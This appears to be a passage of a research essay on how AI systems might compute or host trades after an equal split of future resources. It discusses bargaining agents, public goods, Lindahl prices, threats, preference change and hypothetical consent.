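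This is the best evidence here that people with fair budgets can do better by trading than by taking what a central office assigns. But the office in this case, Feeding America, supplied only about a quarter of the food banks' food and had no good data on the rest. Prendergast finds that with so little information, even a better central rule would have done far worse than the auctions. An AI with an accurate inventory of every warehouse might have come much closer to matching them.

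Food banks can also recover from a bad bid in a way that Ana can't. One that bids too much for cereal on Monday gets new shares that night and can bid again on Tuesday. Prendergast thinks the system depends on a steady flow of food and on food banks expecting to take part indefinitely. The galaxies are split only once, so Ana gets no more of them to make up for a bad trade. A hosted exchange could release claims a little at a time, so that people learn what things trade for before they have given up much.

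Prendergast compares shares to the cigarettes that prisoners of war used as money in German camps, a practice the economist R. A. Radford described in 1945. The prisoners were closer to an equal split than the food banks are, because they received identical parcels, whose contents they then traded according to taste. But the stakes were also low for them, since a bad trade could lose them only part of one parcel.

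### When AI agents do the trading

Few people would want to trade galaxies all day, so most would probably leave it to AI agents. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared people and machines in a game that starts with an equal split. Three players each receive ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value, between 10 cents and a dollar, for each of the other colours. Players take turns, nine in total, to offer chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two accept or decline. The researchers recruited 216 people to play for real money, then gave the same starting positions to two language models and to "Bayesian" agents, programs written for this game that work out what other players want from the offers those players accept and refuse.

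The researchers also calculated the largest total gain possible without leaving anyone worse off than at the start. This is roughly what a planner who knew everyone's values could achieve. The table shows how much of that gain each group obtained.

| | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
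| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

People trading for themselves missed 40% or more of the gains. An exchange with no deadline should do better than one limited to nine turns, but more time wouldn't solve every problem. Qian and colleagues cite a theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite that no method of bargaining can guarantee both that people have no reason to misstate their private values and that they make every worthwhile trade. A buyer who admits how much she wants something may be charged more for it, so she understates its value to her, and sometimes a worthwhile trade is missed. A computed trade avoids this only if the AI can learn people's values without relying on what they choose to tell it.

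GPT-4o did about as well as people overall, but it traded differently. People tended to offer about one chip for one chip. In the three-colour game, GPT-4o gave up almost 1.8 chips for each one it received when others accepted its proposals. Those trades earned it 44 cents on average, compared with $1.21 for people and $3.17 for the Bayesian agents. In the two-colour game, Gemini lost an average of 31 cents on the trades it proposed and others accepted, a loss that would have fallen on anyone who had delegated to it.

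Both language models date from 2024, and agents today are far more capable, so the scores are a poor guide to how well future agents could do. The differences in style may matter more. Each group played only against its own kind, so nobody knows how a Bayesian agent would have done against two copies of Gemini. Qian and colleagues warn that accommodating models could give away too much in more competitive negotiations.

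Anthropic's *Project Deal* tested whether stronger models would gain an advantage. For a week, the AI company's Claude models negotiated for both buyers and sellers in a marketplace for employees at its San Francisco office. According to a secondhand account, AI Insight Log's *Anthropic’s AI‑Powered Marketplace*, 69 people took part, each with a budget of $100. Agents running on Opus, a more capable model, got about $4 more per item than agents running on Haiku, a smaller one, and people often didn't notice that they had the weaker agent. One week in one office is weak evidence about prices, but it is worrying that people didn't notice, because they won't replace an agent they think is doing well.

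### Whether unequal agents undo equal shares

An equal split gives Ana some protection even if Ben's agent bargains much better than hers, because she can always keep her original share. As long as her agent understands her wishes and refuses any deal that leaves her worse off, the most she can lose is her gains from trade.

Her agent may not manage that. In the two-colour game, Gemini made losing trades even though it knew exactly what each chip was worth to its owner. Like Hirshleifer's corn trader, Ben's agent may also know things that hers doesn't, and offer deals that look good only to someone without that information. Even if Ana loses only 1% of her holdings on each trade, she will have 37% left after 100 trades and less than 1% after 500, which software agents could make in a minute. People can also lose their shares all at once by selling cheaply to better-informed buyers, as many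 did with privatization vouchers in the 1990s.

Goldstein and Salib are not very worried about richer people having more AI labour, because markets cope well with differences in what traders can do. They point out that one trader with algorithms can already direct millions of stock transactions a day. This is reasonable if the question is whether the market keeps working. But shares that start equal can become unequal even in a market that works smoothly, and people can use each new advantage to buy a better agent.

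The AI host could give everyone an equally good agent. This would help only if the rules also stopped people from using better ones, or if the host's agents were the best available. Ana would also need to be able to tell her agent what she wants. Modeling her preferences is the same problem here as in a computed trade, but the agent can show her each large deal before signing and learn from her objections.

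The host of an exchange could also make skill matter less. The designers of the food-bank auctions worried that large food banks would have staff free to wait until the last minute and slip in a winning bid, so they chose sealed bids with fixed closing times and posted all the food at least two hours beforehand. A host could go further and collect everyone's orders, find the prices at which supply equals demand, and trade every order at those prices. In a large market, a brilliant negotiator would then gain very little over an ordinary one, though skill would still matter for something that only two people want. The calculation would be the same as in a computed trade, but it would use the orders people had placed instead of predictions of what they would want after reflection. People could also place different orders the next day.

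## Shared goods and threats

Collecting everyone's orders and finding common prices works for things that one person owns. Other things, once they exist, satisfy everyone who wanted them. If Ana and Ben both want an end to cruelty to animals, Ana gets her wish even if Ben pays for all of it. Economists call this a public good. It is a moral public good if people want it to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. Markets are bad at funding such goods, which is the best efficiency argument for computed trade.

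### Why separate trades leave shared goods unfunded

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. An owner can fill her galaxy with simulations of herself, or with flourishing civilizations that everyone values. She values a galaxy of her own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of civilizations, and places no value on other people's simulations. Each person gets a utility of 1 if everyone builds simulations, but 1,000 if everyone builds civilizations, because she values each of the million galaxies at 0.001.

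Suppose Ana is one of the owners. If she switches to civilizations, she gives up 1 and gains 0.001, whatever the others do. If everyone else has switched, she gets 1,000 by joining them and 1,000.999 by keeping her simulations. Everyone is in the same position, so they all build simulations and end up with 1 each, a problem economists call free riding.

Trades between two people don't help. If Ana and Ben agree to switch together, each gives up 1 and gains 0.002. A group needs more than 1,000 members before its members gain anything, and even then people outside it do better. With 2,000 members, each member ends up with 2 and each outsider with 3.

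Forethought also works through an example with 10 billion people and $100 trillion. People can spend on simulations of themselves, on the shared good, or on basics such as food and shelter, which they soon have enough of.

| | Basics | Simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person owns everything | $400 | Nearly all | $0 |
| Equal split, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
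| Equal split with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Here people value a dollar of simulations 5 billion times as much as a dollar of the shared good, so the shared good is worthwhile only if at least 5 billion people pay for it together. A single owner has nobody to share the cost with. But an equal split without coordination can be worse than a single owner. If each extra dollar people spend on themselves benefits them less, one owner of everything eventually gains little from more personal spending and turns to shared projects, while billions of small owners may never reach that point.

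These gains depend on people's preferences. People who learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they thought rarely give it a much larger share of their income. If future people also set aside a fixed share for shared goods regardless of price, coordination won't raise their spending. And if reflection leaves people with no values in common, they have nothing to pool their resources for.

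### Prices that differ from person to person

People buy different amounts of a private good at the same price, but they all get the same amount of a shared good, so their prices for it have to differ. The Swedish economist Erik Lindahl worked this out in 1919. In a Lindahl equilibrium, as *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* (2025) defines it, each person has her own price for the shared good, and everyone asks for the same amount at those prices. The prices add up to the cost of the good.

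In the galaxy example, each person's price for a galaxy of civilizations is a millionth of a galaxy. At that price, Ana's galaxy buys a million galaxies of civilizations, which are worth 1,000 to her, so she chooses to spend her whole galaxy on them.

People who care different amounts about a shared good pay different prices for it. Suppose Ana and Ben each own 100 units of resources, which they can keep or put into a sanctuary for animals that neither will ever visit. Their utility formulas have the same exponents as before, but the resources they keep replace near resources, and the sanctuary replaces distant ones. Ana therefore spends 20 units on the sanctuary and Ben spends 70, which creates a sanctuary of 90 units. Ana's price per unit is 20/90, or about 0.22, and Ben's is 70/90, or about 0.78. At those prices, each wants a sanctuary of exactly 90 units.

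| | Ana keeps | Ben keeps | Sanctuary | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindahl prices | 80 | 30 | 90 | 81.9 | 64.7 |
| Ana claims not to care | 100 | 30 | 70 | 93.1 | 54.3 |
| Equal payments | 43.6 | 43.6 | 112.7 | 52.8 | 84.8 |

The AI can find the first row with nearly the same program that it uses for private goods. *Fisher Meets Lindahl* (Tao and Zheng, 2025) proves that for utilities of this kind, a Lindahl equilibrium maximizes the product of people's utilities. Nobody has to pay the prices, which *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem* (2016) treats as hypothetical and uses only to find the allocation. That paper also cites a proof by Duncan Foley that the result is in the core, which means no group could do better by withdrawing with its own resources.

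But the result isn't envy-free. Ana and Ben have the same sanctuary, and she has 50 more units for herself, so Ben would rather be in her position. Gul and Pesendorfer (2020), in *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule*, point out that the envy test is hard to apply to shared goods because people may pay different amounts for the same thing. Equal payments would pass the test, but in the efficient version (last row), each pays about 56 units and Ana is worse off than the 60.6 she could have had by using her 100 units alone. At least in cases like this one, a computed trade that includes shared goods therefore can't promise both that nobody envies anyone and that nobody loses by taking part.

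Sometimes people want opposite things from the same decision. In Gul and Pesendorfer's example, half of a town wants project A, half wants project B, and each person has a budget of 1. For each person, the certainty of their preferred project has a price of 2 and the other project is free. Everyone can therefore afford a 50% chance of getting their way, and the town tosses a coin. This is fair, but it may be hard to accept for a decision about the Earth, since there is only one.

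### Why people would misstate their values

In the second row of the table, Ana pretends not to care about the sanctuary. The AI charges her nothing, Ben pays for 70 units by himself, and her utility rises from 81.9 to 93.1. The economist Paul Samuelson described this problem in 1954. *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017) quotes him: "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals".

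The problem gets worse in larger groups, because each person's payment makes less difference to the result. *Mechanism Design by a Politician* (2024) describes the basic result that funding collapses as the group grows if people can opt out, each person's value for the good is private and independent of everyone else's, and payments have to cover the cost.

A computed trade can avoid this collapse because people can't opt out, and because the AI may be able to work out what they value without asking them. Even an imperfect estimate could help. *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value* describes an experiment in which researchers used brain scans to predict how much people valued a public good, then combined the predictions with a payment scheme. According to Reason's *A Solution to the Free Rider Problem*, participants told the truth 98% of the time once they understood the rules. Ian Krajbich,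 one of the researchers, said that knowing something about people's values lets him penalize them when he thinks they are lying.

This is encouraging for an AI with weak models of people, because it can use those models to check what people report. But it can only check reports about what Ana wants now, not estimates of what she would want after long reflection.

### Contracts that bind only if others sign

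A hosted exchange could offer assurance contracts, in which people promise to pay for a shared good only if enough others promise too. Ana needn't worry about giving up her galaxy alone. If the contract requires everyone's signature, nobody can free-ride, because the good isn't provided if anyone refuses to sign. But one stubborn person can block the deal for a million others, and so can a mistake about whether one of them wants the good. People who know the deal depends on them can also demand payment for their signatures.

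A lower threshold makes the contract less fragile but brings back free riding. Forethought models a contract among 1,000 people that takes effect if 90% sign. Each signatory then pays $1, and each person values a dollar of the shared good at one cent. If 900 people sign, everyone gets $9 of value, including those who didn't sign. Signing helps Ana only if exactly 899 others have signed. If more have signed, the contract succeeds without her, and she would pay a dollar for one more cent of value. If fewer have, her signature has no effect.

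In one equilibrium nobody signs. In another, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract succeeds about a third of the time. Larger groups do better if the gains grow with them, but the gains have to be enormous. With 100 million people, the contract almost never succeeds even when success would give each signatory $900 of value for $1.

In the same model, the million galaxy owners do better. With a 90% threshold, their contract succeeds about 81% of the time, but this requires each owner to sign with a probability of about 90.03%. At 89.9%, the contract would succeed less than once in a thousand times. It's hard to believe that real people, or even their AI agents, would hit such a narrow target without somebody coordinating them.

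Forethought considers some refinements. A dominant assurance contract pays signatories a small amount if the deal fails, but this doesn't make people less tempted to let others pay for a deal that succeeds. Quadratic funding matches people's donations, but somebody has to supply the matching money. Forethought also cites a proof by Saijo and Yamato that some classes of one-shot voluntary schemes can't guarantee that everyone contributes. Schemes with several rounds, in which people can see who has paid so far, might work better.

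With advanced technology, people might also change their own values to avoid paying. Suppose Ana knows that the AI will soon invite everyone who cares about animals to fund the sanctuary. She could modify herself to stop caring, and the AI would then leave her out. The present Ana would get her sanctuary at other people's expense. If everyone did this, nobody would build it. The AI could announce that it will include everyone who ever cared, but Ana might commit to refusing before the announcement, so each side has a reason to commit first.

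A computed trade has this problem too if people expect it. It would do better if it used records of what people wanted before anyone knew about the scheme, or if the idealization procedure ignored changes that people made to avoid contributing. The second approach would require the AI to judge Ana's motives for changing her mind, and it might mistake a sincere change for a strategic one.

### Taxes

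Governments already get around holdouts by making people pay. In *moral public goods*, Paul Christiano, who coined the term "moral public good", describes a kingdom where every noble would like all the nobles to give to the peasants, but none cares enough to give alone. A tax can then leave every noble better off by his own standards. Christiano rejects the libertarian claim that donations could achieve the same result, because compulsion is what makes the others pay.

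The host of an exchange could collect taxes in the same way, and Forethought thinks this is the most promising approach. It prefers power to be widely distributed, with a government that taxes people to fund the shared goods they vote for. The designers could also collect the tax before the split by holding back a tenth of the galaxies for shared projects and dividing the rest.

Taxes in a hosted exchange force people to contribute, as a computed trade does, but don't adjust what each person pays to how much they value the shared good. An equal tax charges Ana as much as Ben for a sanctuary she wants much less, and some people would pay for things they don't want at all. A majority might also vote for shared goods that do harm. Forethought's examples are excessive punishment of wrongdoers, which it considers worse than nothing, and leaving huge regions of space as nature preserves, which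 it considers worth less than letting people spend the resources on themselves.

A computed trade also has to deal with harmful shared goods and competing groups. If a nationalist values benefits to her country 100 times as much as benefits to everyone, she would rather pool resources with a billion compatriots than with all 10 billion people. The AI would be following her preferences if it arranged this, so even perfect coordination may not fund the most widely shared goods.

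### Threats

People can also bargain by threatening to do things that others hate. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are hopeful about trade between people with different moral views, but they worry that threats could undo the benefits. In their example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

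Threats can do great damage even if people rarely carry them out. Suppose people spend 1% of all resources on the worst things they have threatened to do. If bad things count as much as good ones, the future loses only 2 percentage points of its value. But as MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate, if bad things count 100 times as much, that 1% outweighs everything good. Even if nobody carries out a threat, people who refuse to make threats could lose most of their resources to people who make them.

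Shared values make a group easier to threaten, because a single threat can frighten all of its members. Free riding might protect them a little, since each would want the others to pay the ransom. But a government that can tax people to build a sanctuary can also tax them to pay Alice, even if each would rather leave the payment to others.

### Choosing a starting point

In a bargain, what people get depends on what they would have without a deal. Suppose Ana and Ben each own 100 units of resources and want nothing that the other has, so they have no reason to trade and each keeps 100. Now suppose Ana can spend 1 unit on hurting animals, and Ben would give up 50 units to prevent it. If talks fail and Ana carries out her threat, she has 99 units and Ben is as badly off as if he had only 50. A deal in which nobody hurts any animals leaves them with 200 units in total, 51 more than if talks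 fail. Nash's bargaining rule splits this gain equally, so Ana ends up with 124.5 units and Ben with 75.5.

An AI that accurately predicted how Ana and Ben would bargain might therefore reward Ana for a threat she never had to make. To avoid this, the designers can choose a starting point where each person has an equal share and nobody does anything merely to hurt anyone else. The AI then leaves Ana and Ben with 100 each.

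Designers of a computed trade based on prices must make the same decision when they draw up the inventory. If Ana's title includes the right to hurt animals, the AI will treat that right as something Ben can buy from her. If nobody has that right, she can't sell it. But the computed trade removes threats only from its own calculation, so once Ana has her galaxy, she can threaten Ben unless the AI also restricts what she can do there.

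A hosted exchange needs such restrictions from the start. The simplest is to ban the worst acts, so that nobody can credibly threaten them. Nightwatchmen or similar guards could enforce the ban in distant galaxies. The host could also refuse to enforce contracts that people sign under threat.

But bans can't cover everything somebody might hate. Ana could threaten to fill a galaxy with statues mocking Ben's religion. If the host banned the statues because they offend Ben, anyone could veto anyone else's plans by taking offense. If the host allowed them, Ana could demand payment from Ben in return for not building them.

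### Telling a threat from a refusal to trade

Suppose the AI receives a contract in which Ben pays Ana 25 units and Ana promises not to keep animals in cruel conditions. The same wording could describe an ordinary trade or extortion, depending on Ana's motives. If she was planning a farm because she likes cheap meat, the contract is an ordinary trade, much like paying a landowner to leave a forest standing. It is extortion if she has no interest in farming and thought of it only because Ben would pay her not to.

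To tell them apart, the AI needs to know what Ana would have done if Ben could not have paid her. An AI that hosts an exchange and sees only the contracts can't know this. An AI that computes the trade has an advantage if it can predict this from its model of Ana, but the answer isn't always clear. She might have started a farm partly for the meat and partly in the hope of a payment. She could also give herself a real taste for cruelty so that her plan would pass the test.

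Refusing to help can also look like a threat. Suppose Ana says she won't pay for any of the sanctuary unless Ben pays most of the cost. If she owes nothing towards it, she is just bargaining hard, but if her fair contribution is 20 units, she is using the animals to get out of paying it. The AI can't choose between these descriptions without deciding what Ana owes, and the equal split doesn't determine that.

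MacAskill and Moorhouse worry less about threats to withhold something good, because threatening a specific harm usually gives more leverage for the same resources. That makes bans on the worst harms a sensible priority. But they aren't confident that any legal system could reliably prevent threats while being stable and acceptable to everyone. Existing laws against extortion, blackmail and contracts signed under duress don't rule out all value-destroying threats, which they take as evidence that such threats are hard to define objectively. An AI would apply a definition better than courts do, but someone would still have to supply it.

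### Trade within one agent

finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026) summarizes Forethought's case for early deals, such as the resource-sharing deal between the United States and China. A commenter called OscarD replied that they should build a single superintelligence together. Each country would have some influence in its "moral parliament", a decision procedure in which different values have representatives. He worried that two separate powers might fight, threaten each other, or waste resources in a race to claim more of space. He thought that moral trades would be easier within one agent than between two.

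For example, suppose each country controls 100 units of resources, values a unit spent on its own culture at 1, and values a unit spent on a shared good at 0.6. Acting separately, each spends everything on its own culture and gets 100. If both spent everything on the shared good, each would get 120, but either would then do better by switching back. A joint AI that maximizes the sum of their values funds the shared good, because a unit spent on it adds 1.2 to the sum, while a unit spent on either culture adds only 1. This requires no contract, and nobody has to check whether the other side is contributing. Neither side can threaten to withdraw its resources, because it no longer controls them.

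The AI still needs a way to weigh one country's values against the other's. If it mistakenly doubled all the American values, a unit of American culture would add 2 and a unit of the shared good 1.8, so the AI would spend all 200 units on American culture and none on anything China values. Maximizing the product of the two utilities avoids this error, because doubling one side's numbers doesn't change which plan is best. But each side could still gain by understating how much it values the shared good. And if each representative in the moral parliament controlled a separate budget, free riding would start again inside the AI.

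The two countries would also have to negotiate the joint AI's design while they were still separate, and each could threaten to build its own if it didn't like the terms. OscarD acknowledged that his proposal was far from politically realistic, but he thought it was not much less feasible than a treaty to share resources. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, replied that if the two countries were willing to cooperate this closely, he would much rather they agreed not to build a superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to make one safe.

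## What happens when people's preferences change

In the 1950s, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu worked out the conditions under which trading once at the start gives the same result as trading for ever. If all these conditions held, it would hardly matter whether the AI computed the trade at launch or hosted an exchange. The two designs give different results when a condition fails, for example because some markets are missing or some traders know more than others. Another condition is that people keep the preferences they had when they made their plans.

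### When one round of trading is enough

Suppose that on the first day people can trade claims to every good, at every date, in every possible outcome. One such claim might entitle its holder to a unit of starlight in the year 3000 if the total stock of resources turns out to be small. Each person buys the plan she likes best among those she can afford. If the market reopened in the year 3000, nobody would need to trade. People would already have what they had planned for the outcome that occurred, and any swap that appealed to them then would have appealed to them on the first day too.

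Arrow showed that people need far fewer markets if trading continues. With 100 possible outcomes and 50 goods, a single round of trading requires 5,000 claims, one for each good in each outcome. If people instead start by trading 100 claims that each pay money in one outcome, and buy the 50 goods later in ordinary markets, they need only 150 markets, but they have to foresee what prices would be in each outcome. In *Efficiency and Equilibrium when Preferences are Time-Inconsistent*, Luttmer and Mariotti (2005) explain why the two arrangements are equivalent. People can afford the same plans under both, and those whose preferences are consistent over time won't want to revise their plans later.

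Some changes of taste leave this equivalence intact. For example, a woman who expects to want a bigger house once she has children can buy a claim to one now. The equivalence can fail when people don't foresee the change, can't write a contract that depends on it, or foresee it but don't want to provide for it.

### Ben changes his mind

In the trade at market prices, Ana ended up with 0.727 of the near resources and 0.222 of the distant ones. Ben got the rest, which gave him a utility of 0.568. Some years later, Ben unexpectedly comes to care about near resources as much as Ana does, so his utility function is now the same as hers, n^0.8 d^0.2.

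| After Ben's change | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| The allocation is locked | 0.574 | 0.336 |
| The market reopens | 0.626 | 0.374 |
| The AI recomputes from a fresh equal split | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Ben and Ana now both want to spend 80% of their wealth on near resources, so if the market reopens, near resources become four times as expensive as distant ones. Ben originally gave up 0.227 of the near resources for 0.278 of the distant ones. He now has to sell 0.404 of the distant resources to get back only 0.101 of the near ones. He ends up with 37.4% of everything, and Ana has 62.6%. Recomputing from current holdings gives the same result, because the AI would be calculating the same trade.

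Ana gains from this without doing anything, because she owns what Ben now wants. A new equal split would take away that gain and everything she gained from the first trade. She could fairly complain that her tastes never changed and that she kept her side of a bargain Ben was happy with.

Ben loses in the reopened market because prices change, and prices change only if many people change their minds in the same direction. Suppose there are a million people with Ana's tastes and a million with Ben's. If one Ben changes his mind, prices stay the same, so he can trade for a bundle like Ana's, worth 0.574. If half of the Bens change, each Ben who changes gets 0.440. If all of them do, each gets 0.374. An open market therefore works very well when scattered individuals change their tastes, but much less well when many people's tastes shift together. Long reflection with an AI's help might well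 produce common shifts, since a good argument that persuades one person is likely to persuade others.

Ben does even worse if his tastes keep changing back and forth. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* points out that a consumer with changing tastes is generally vulnerable to a "money pump", a series of voluntary trades that leave her poorer. It also gives a condition on preferences under which trading in a market can't impoverish her this way. If Ben returns to his old tastes, trades at the new prices, and then comes to share Ana's tastes again, his share of everything falls from 37.4% to 28.2%. He loses about a quarter of what he has in each full cycle, without anyone cheating him, because his own demand raises the price of whatever he wants.

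If Ben had known on the first day that his tastes might change, he could have protected himself by offering Ana the same swap with a clause cancelling it if they did. Ana would still have had a reason to accept, because she would get 0.574 if Ben's tastes stayed the same and 0.500 if they changed, compared with 0.500 either way without a deal. With complete markets and logarithmic utility, they would agree to this conditional swap however likely the change was. So in this example, a fresh equal split gives Ben what this contract would have given him.

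Such a clause is hard to enforce when people can lie about their tastes. If galaxies became cheaper, every owner who regretted buying one would claim that their tastes had changed, and the AI would have to tell them apart from Ben. Ben also has to want the clause, and he won't pay for it if he regards the love of land he might develop in middle age as a weakness he shouldn't indulge.

### Plans that people would later revise

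Economists have studied this kind of conflict mainly in the case of patience. In Luttmer and Mariotti's model, people live for three periods. Suppose someone gives a weight of 1 to the present and 0.5 to each of the next two periods. In the first period, she values the second and third equally, so with logarithmic utility and constant prices she would divide 100 units between them 50–50. When the second period arrives, its weight rises to 1 while the third's stays at 0.5, so she now wants 67 units at once and 33 later. She can make that change if the market is open, but a plan fixed in the first period holds her to 50 and 50.

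Locking in the first plan does less harm if everyone's preferences change in the same way than if they change differently. When they change in the same way, everyone would like to consume more immediately in the second period, but nobody is willing to sell present goods. Luttmer and Mariotti prove that if people share the same weights, any allocation that is efficient by first-period preferences is also renegotiation-proof, so no later swap would suit everyone. This no longer holds if some people's plans are less consistent than others'. Someone who has grown impatient could then sell future goods to someone who hasn't, and both would welcome the trade. Ana and Ben are in this position because he has changed and she hasn't, so a locked allocation prevents a trade they both want.

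The reopened market is also flawed. Luttmer and Mariotti find that, judged by first-period preferences, its equilibrium is inefficient except in special cases, such as when everyone has the same power function for utility or when the total supply is the same in the last two periods. A person who knows that her later self will overspend changes how much she saves. The size of the change depends on what fraction of an extra unit the later self would consume at once, which usually differs between people. People facing the same prices therefore value present goods against future ones differently, so they miss some beneficial trades. In a companion paper, *Competitive equilibrium when preferences change over time*, Luttmer and Mariotti (2006) show that under fairly general conditions there are still prices at which supply equals demand, even though each consumer is playing a game against her later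 selves.

When preferences change, a trade computed once and then enforced can be more efficient than continued trading. This weakens Goldstein and Salib's argument that an AI planner can't improve on a competitive market because such a market is already efficient. But efficiency here is measured by the preferences people had on the first day, and a defender of hosted exchange can ask why those should be the ones that count. *Time-inconsistent preferences in a general equilibrium model* (2006) presents four possible concepts of efficiency for people whose preferences change, both for "naïve" people, who don't recognize that their preferences will change, and for "sophisticated" people, who do. An AI can calculate the efficient outcome under any of these concepts, but its designers have to choose one, and that means deciding how to count future preferences.

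### Whether an earlier self can bind a later one

The best-known example of someone trying to bind himself against a change in his own values comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) quotes it in full. In nineteenth-century Russia, a young socialist will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he later begs her. "I regard my ideals as essential to me", he tells her, and if he loses them, she is to think of the man who asks as a corrupted later self. In middle age he does ask, and she refuses, which Parfit thinks is right.

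A hosted exchange could offer the same service. Young Ben could tell the AI never to register a resale of his galaxies, whatever an older Ben said, and the AI would be much less likely than a wife to give in to repeated requests.

Parfit's reasoning depends on his account of what makes someone the same person over time, which distinguishes two relations (Parfit 1973). Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Continuity is a chain of such links. A man may remember nothing of a particular day twenty years ago, even though on every day since he could remember the day before. Connectedness comes in degrees, so where it is weak, Parfit finds it natural to speak of an earlier and a later self. On this view, only the young socialist to whom the wife made her promise could release her from it, and he no longer exists.

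Beck accepts this for the sake of argument and finds that it also undermines the original arrangement. If promises belong to selves, then one self can't bind another, just as nobody can make a promise on a stranger's behalf. But the young man has signed away an inheritance that his later self will receive. He was entitled to give away only what he himself would inherit, and if he were still a socialist by then, he would not ask his wife to revoke anything. If twenty years can give him a new self, they may have given his wife one too, and that new self promised nothing. Beck adds that the wife is arguably a widow, since the man she married no longer exists, while the document requires the consent of his wife. If both have changed only partly, she keeps some obligation and he keeps some power to release her, and Beck sees no way to tell whether these cancel out.

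Beck's objection undermines a permanent order from Ben against resale, whichever view of persons is right. If later Ben is the same person, he can withdraw his own order. If he is somebody else, young Ben had no right to give it. The sale to Ana is different because she has a claim of her own. Even if Ben is free to change his plans for his galaxies, he can't take back the land he sold her just because he has changed his mind.

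Someone who takes the idea of separate selves very seriously might reply that later Ben never got an equal share, because he is like a person born after launch who inherited whatever a predecessor happened to leave. That would be a reason to repeat the equal split. But Ana's self would fade over time too, so no property title could safely last more than a few decades, and nobody could start a thousand-year project. One Kantian reply to Parfit is that people have good practical reasons to treat themselves as single agents, whatever the metaphysics. Anomaly (2008) argues in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* that such replies fail. Even so, a system of property needs owners who last, which is a reason to treat Ben as one owner even if his earlier and later selves are distinct.

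The philosopher Richard Pettigrew takes a less drastic view in LSE's *Dementia, decision making and changing selves*. He compares his present self to the head of a university department, a job that rotates among its members. The head may give her own projects some extra weight while she is in charge, but she must also answer to the rest of the department. In his book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew would let the present self give more weight to selves whose outlook is close to its own. Past selves count too, at least when the present self benefits from their sacrifices.

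This approach suits an owner who has to choose a bundle for life. Suppose Ben can trade only once, and there are enough people that prices stay at 1.1 and 0.9. He thinks he may come to care about near resources as Ana does, and he gives this possible later self a fifth of the weight in his choice.

| Ben buys for | Worth to Ben now | Worth to Ben if he changes |
|---|---|---|
| His present self only | 0.568 | 0.336 |
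| 80% present self, 20% later self | 0.556 | 0.411 |
| Each self equally | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Giving Ben's later self a little weight leaves present Ben 0.012 worse off and would leave later Ben 0.074 better off. The next increases in that weight hurt present Ben more, and with equal weights Ben doesn't trade at all. An adviser in a hosted exchange could show Ben this table before he signs. An AI computing the trade would have to choose the weights itself, unless its designers let Ben set them.

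### Whether an idealized self can bind an actual one

A computed trade relies on what an idealized Ben would have agreed to, not on anything an earlier Ben did agree to. The idealized Ben never exists, so he has no promises to keep and won't have to live with the result. The only reason to defer to him is that he knows more and has thought for longer.

Dworkin raised the obvious objection in 1973, eight years before he published the clamshell auction. He was responding to the philosopher John Rawls, who had argued that principles of justice are those people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". If a player would have accepted a rule before a game began, his reasons for accepting it may also be good reasons to apply it to him during the game, but the fact that he would have agreed adds nothing to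 them. An actual agreement does add a reason, even when it was unwise. If Ben signed a bad contract after misjudging his own interests, his signature is still a reason to hold him to it, but there is no such reason if an AI made the same swap for him.

This seems to conflict with Dworkin's own proposal to tax people as if they had bought insurance in an imaginary market. But the two are compatible if we read the imaginary policies as a way to work out how much compensation is fair. On that reading, fairness justifies the tax, rather than anyone's consent.

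Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, defends hypothetical consent as a way to show that a principle is justified, but not that anyone may enforce it. On theories like Rawls's, a principle is just because suitably idealized people would choose it, but their choice doesn't permit anyone to use force. Suppose someone weeds Stark's garden without asking and then demands $25, on the grounds that she would have agreed to pay if he had asked. She might well have agreed, but he has no right to take the money. "Only actual consent sanctions coercion", she writes, at least where consent is supposed to be the justification.

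A computed trade looks a lot like the gardener's demand. The AI takes Ben's share of the land, gives him galaxies, and explains that he would have accepted. On Stark's view, the AI needs some other reason to impose the swap. She notes that for governments, Rawls relied on a natural duty to support just institutions. The designers could appeal to a similar duty, but they would first have to show that the institution is just, and that argument would be more about the general rules than about Ben's swap.

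Hosted exchange has this problem too. Nobody consents to the equal split, the list of people who count, or the contract rules. Stark quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who says that people can't choose whether to live under a political system, and that showing they all have sufficient reason to accept it is as close as one can come to making it voluntary. Stark thinks this is further from voluntary than Nagel suggests. If a patient has good reason to undergo surgery but refuses and gets it anyway, the surgery isn't voluntary. So both designs need hypothetical consent, or a substitute for it, for their basic rules, and computed trade also needs it for each transfer.

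Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, gives hypothetical consent more weight than Dworkin does. He argues that whether it can replace actual consent depends on why actual consent matters, though he grants that it often looks useless, since "hypothetical water" doesn't quench anyone's thirst. Consent matters partly because it keeps people from having to live against their deepest commitments, a concern he calls nonalienation, and partly because some decisions are theirs to make, which he calls sovereignty. He argues that hypothetical consent can serve the first purpose but not the second.

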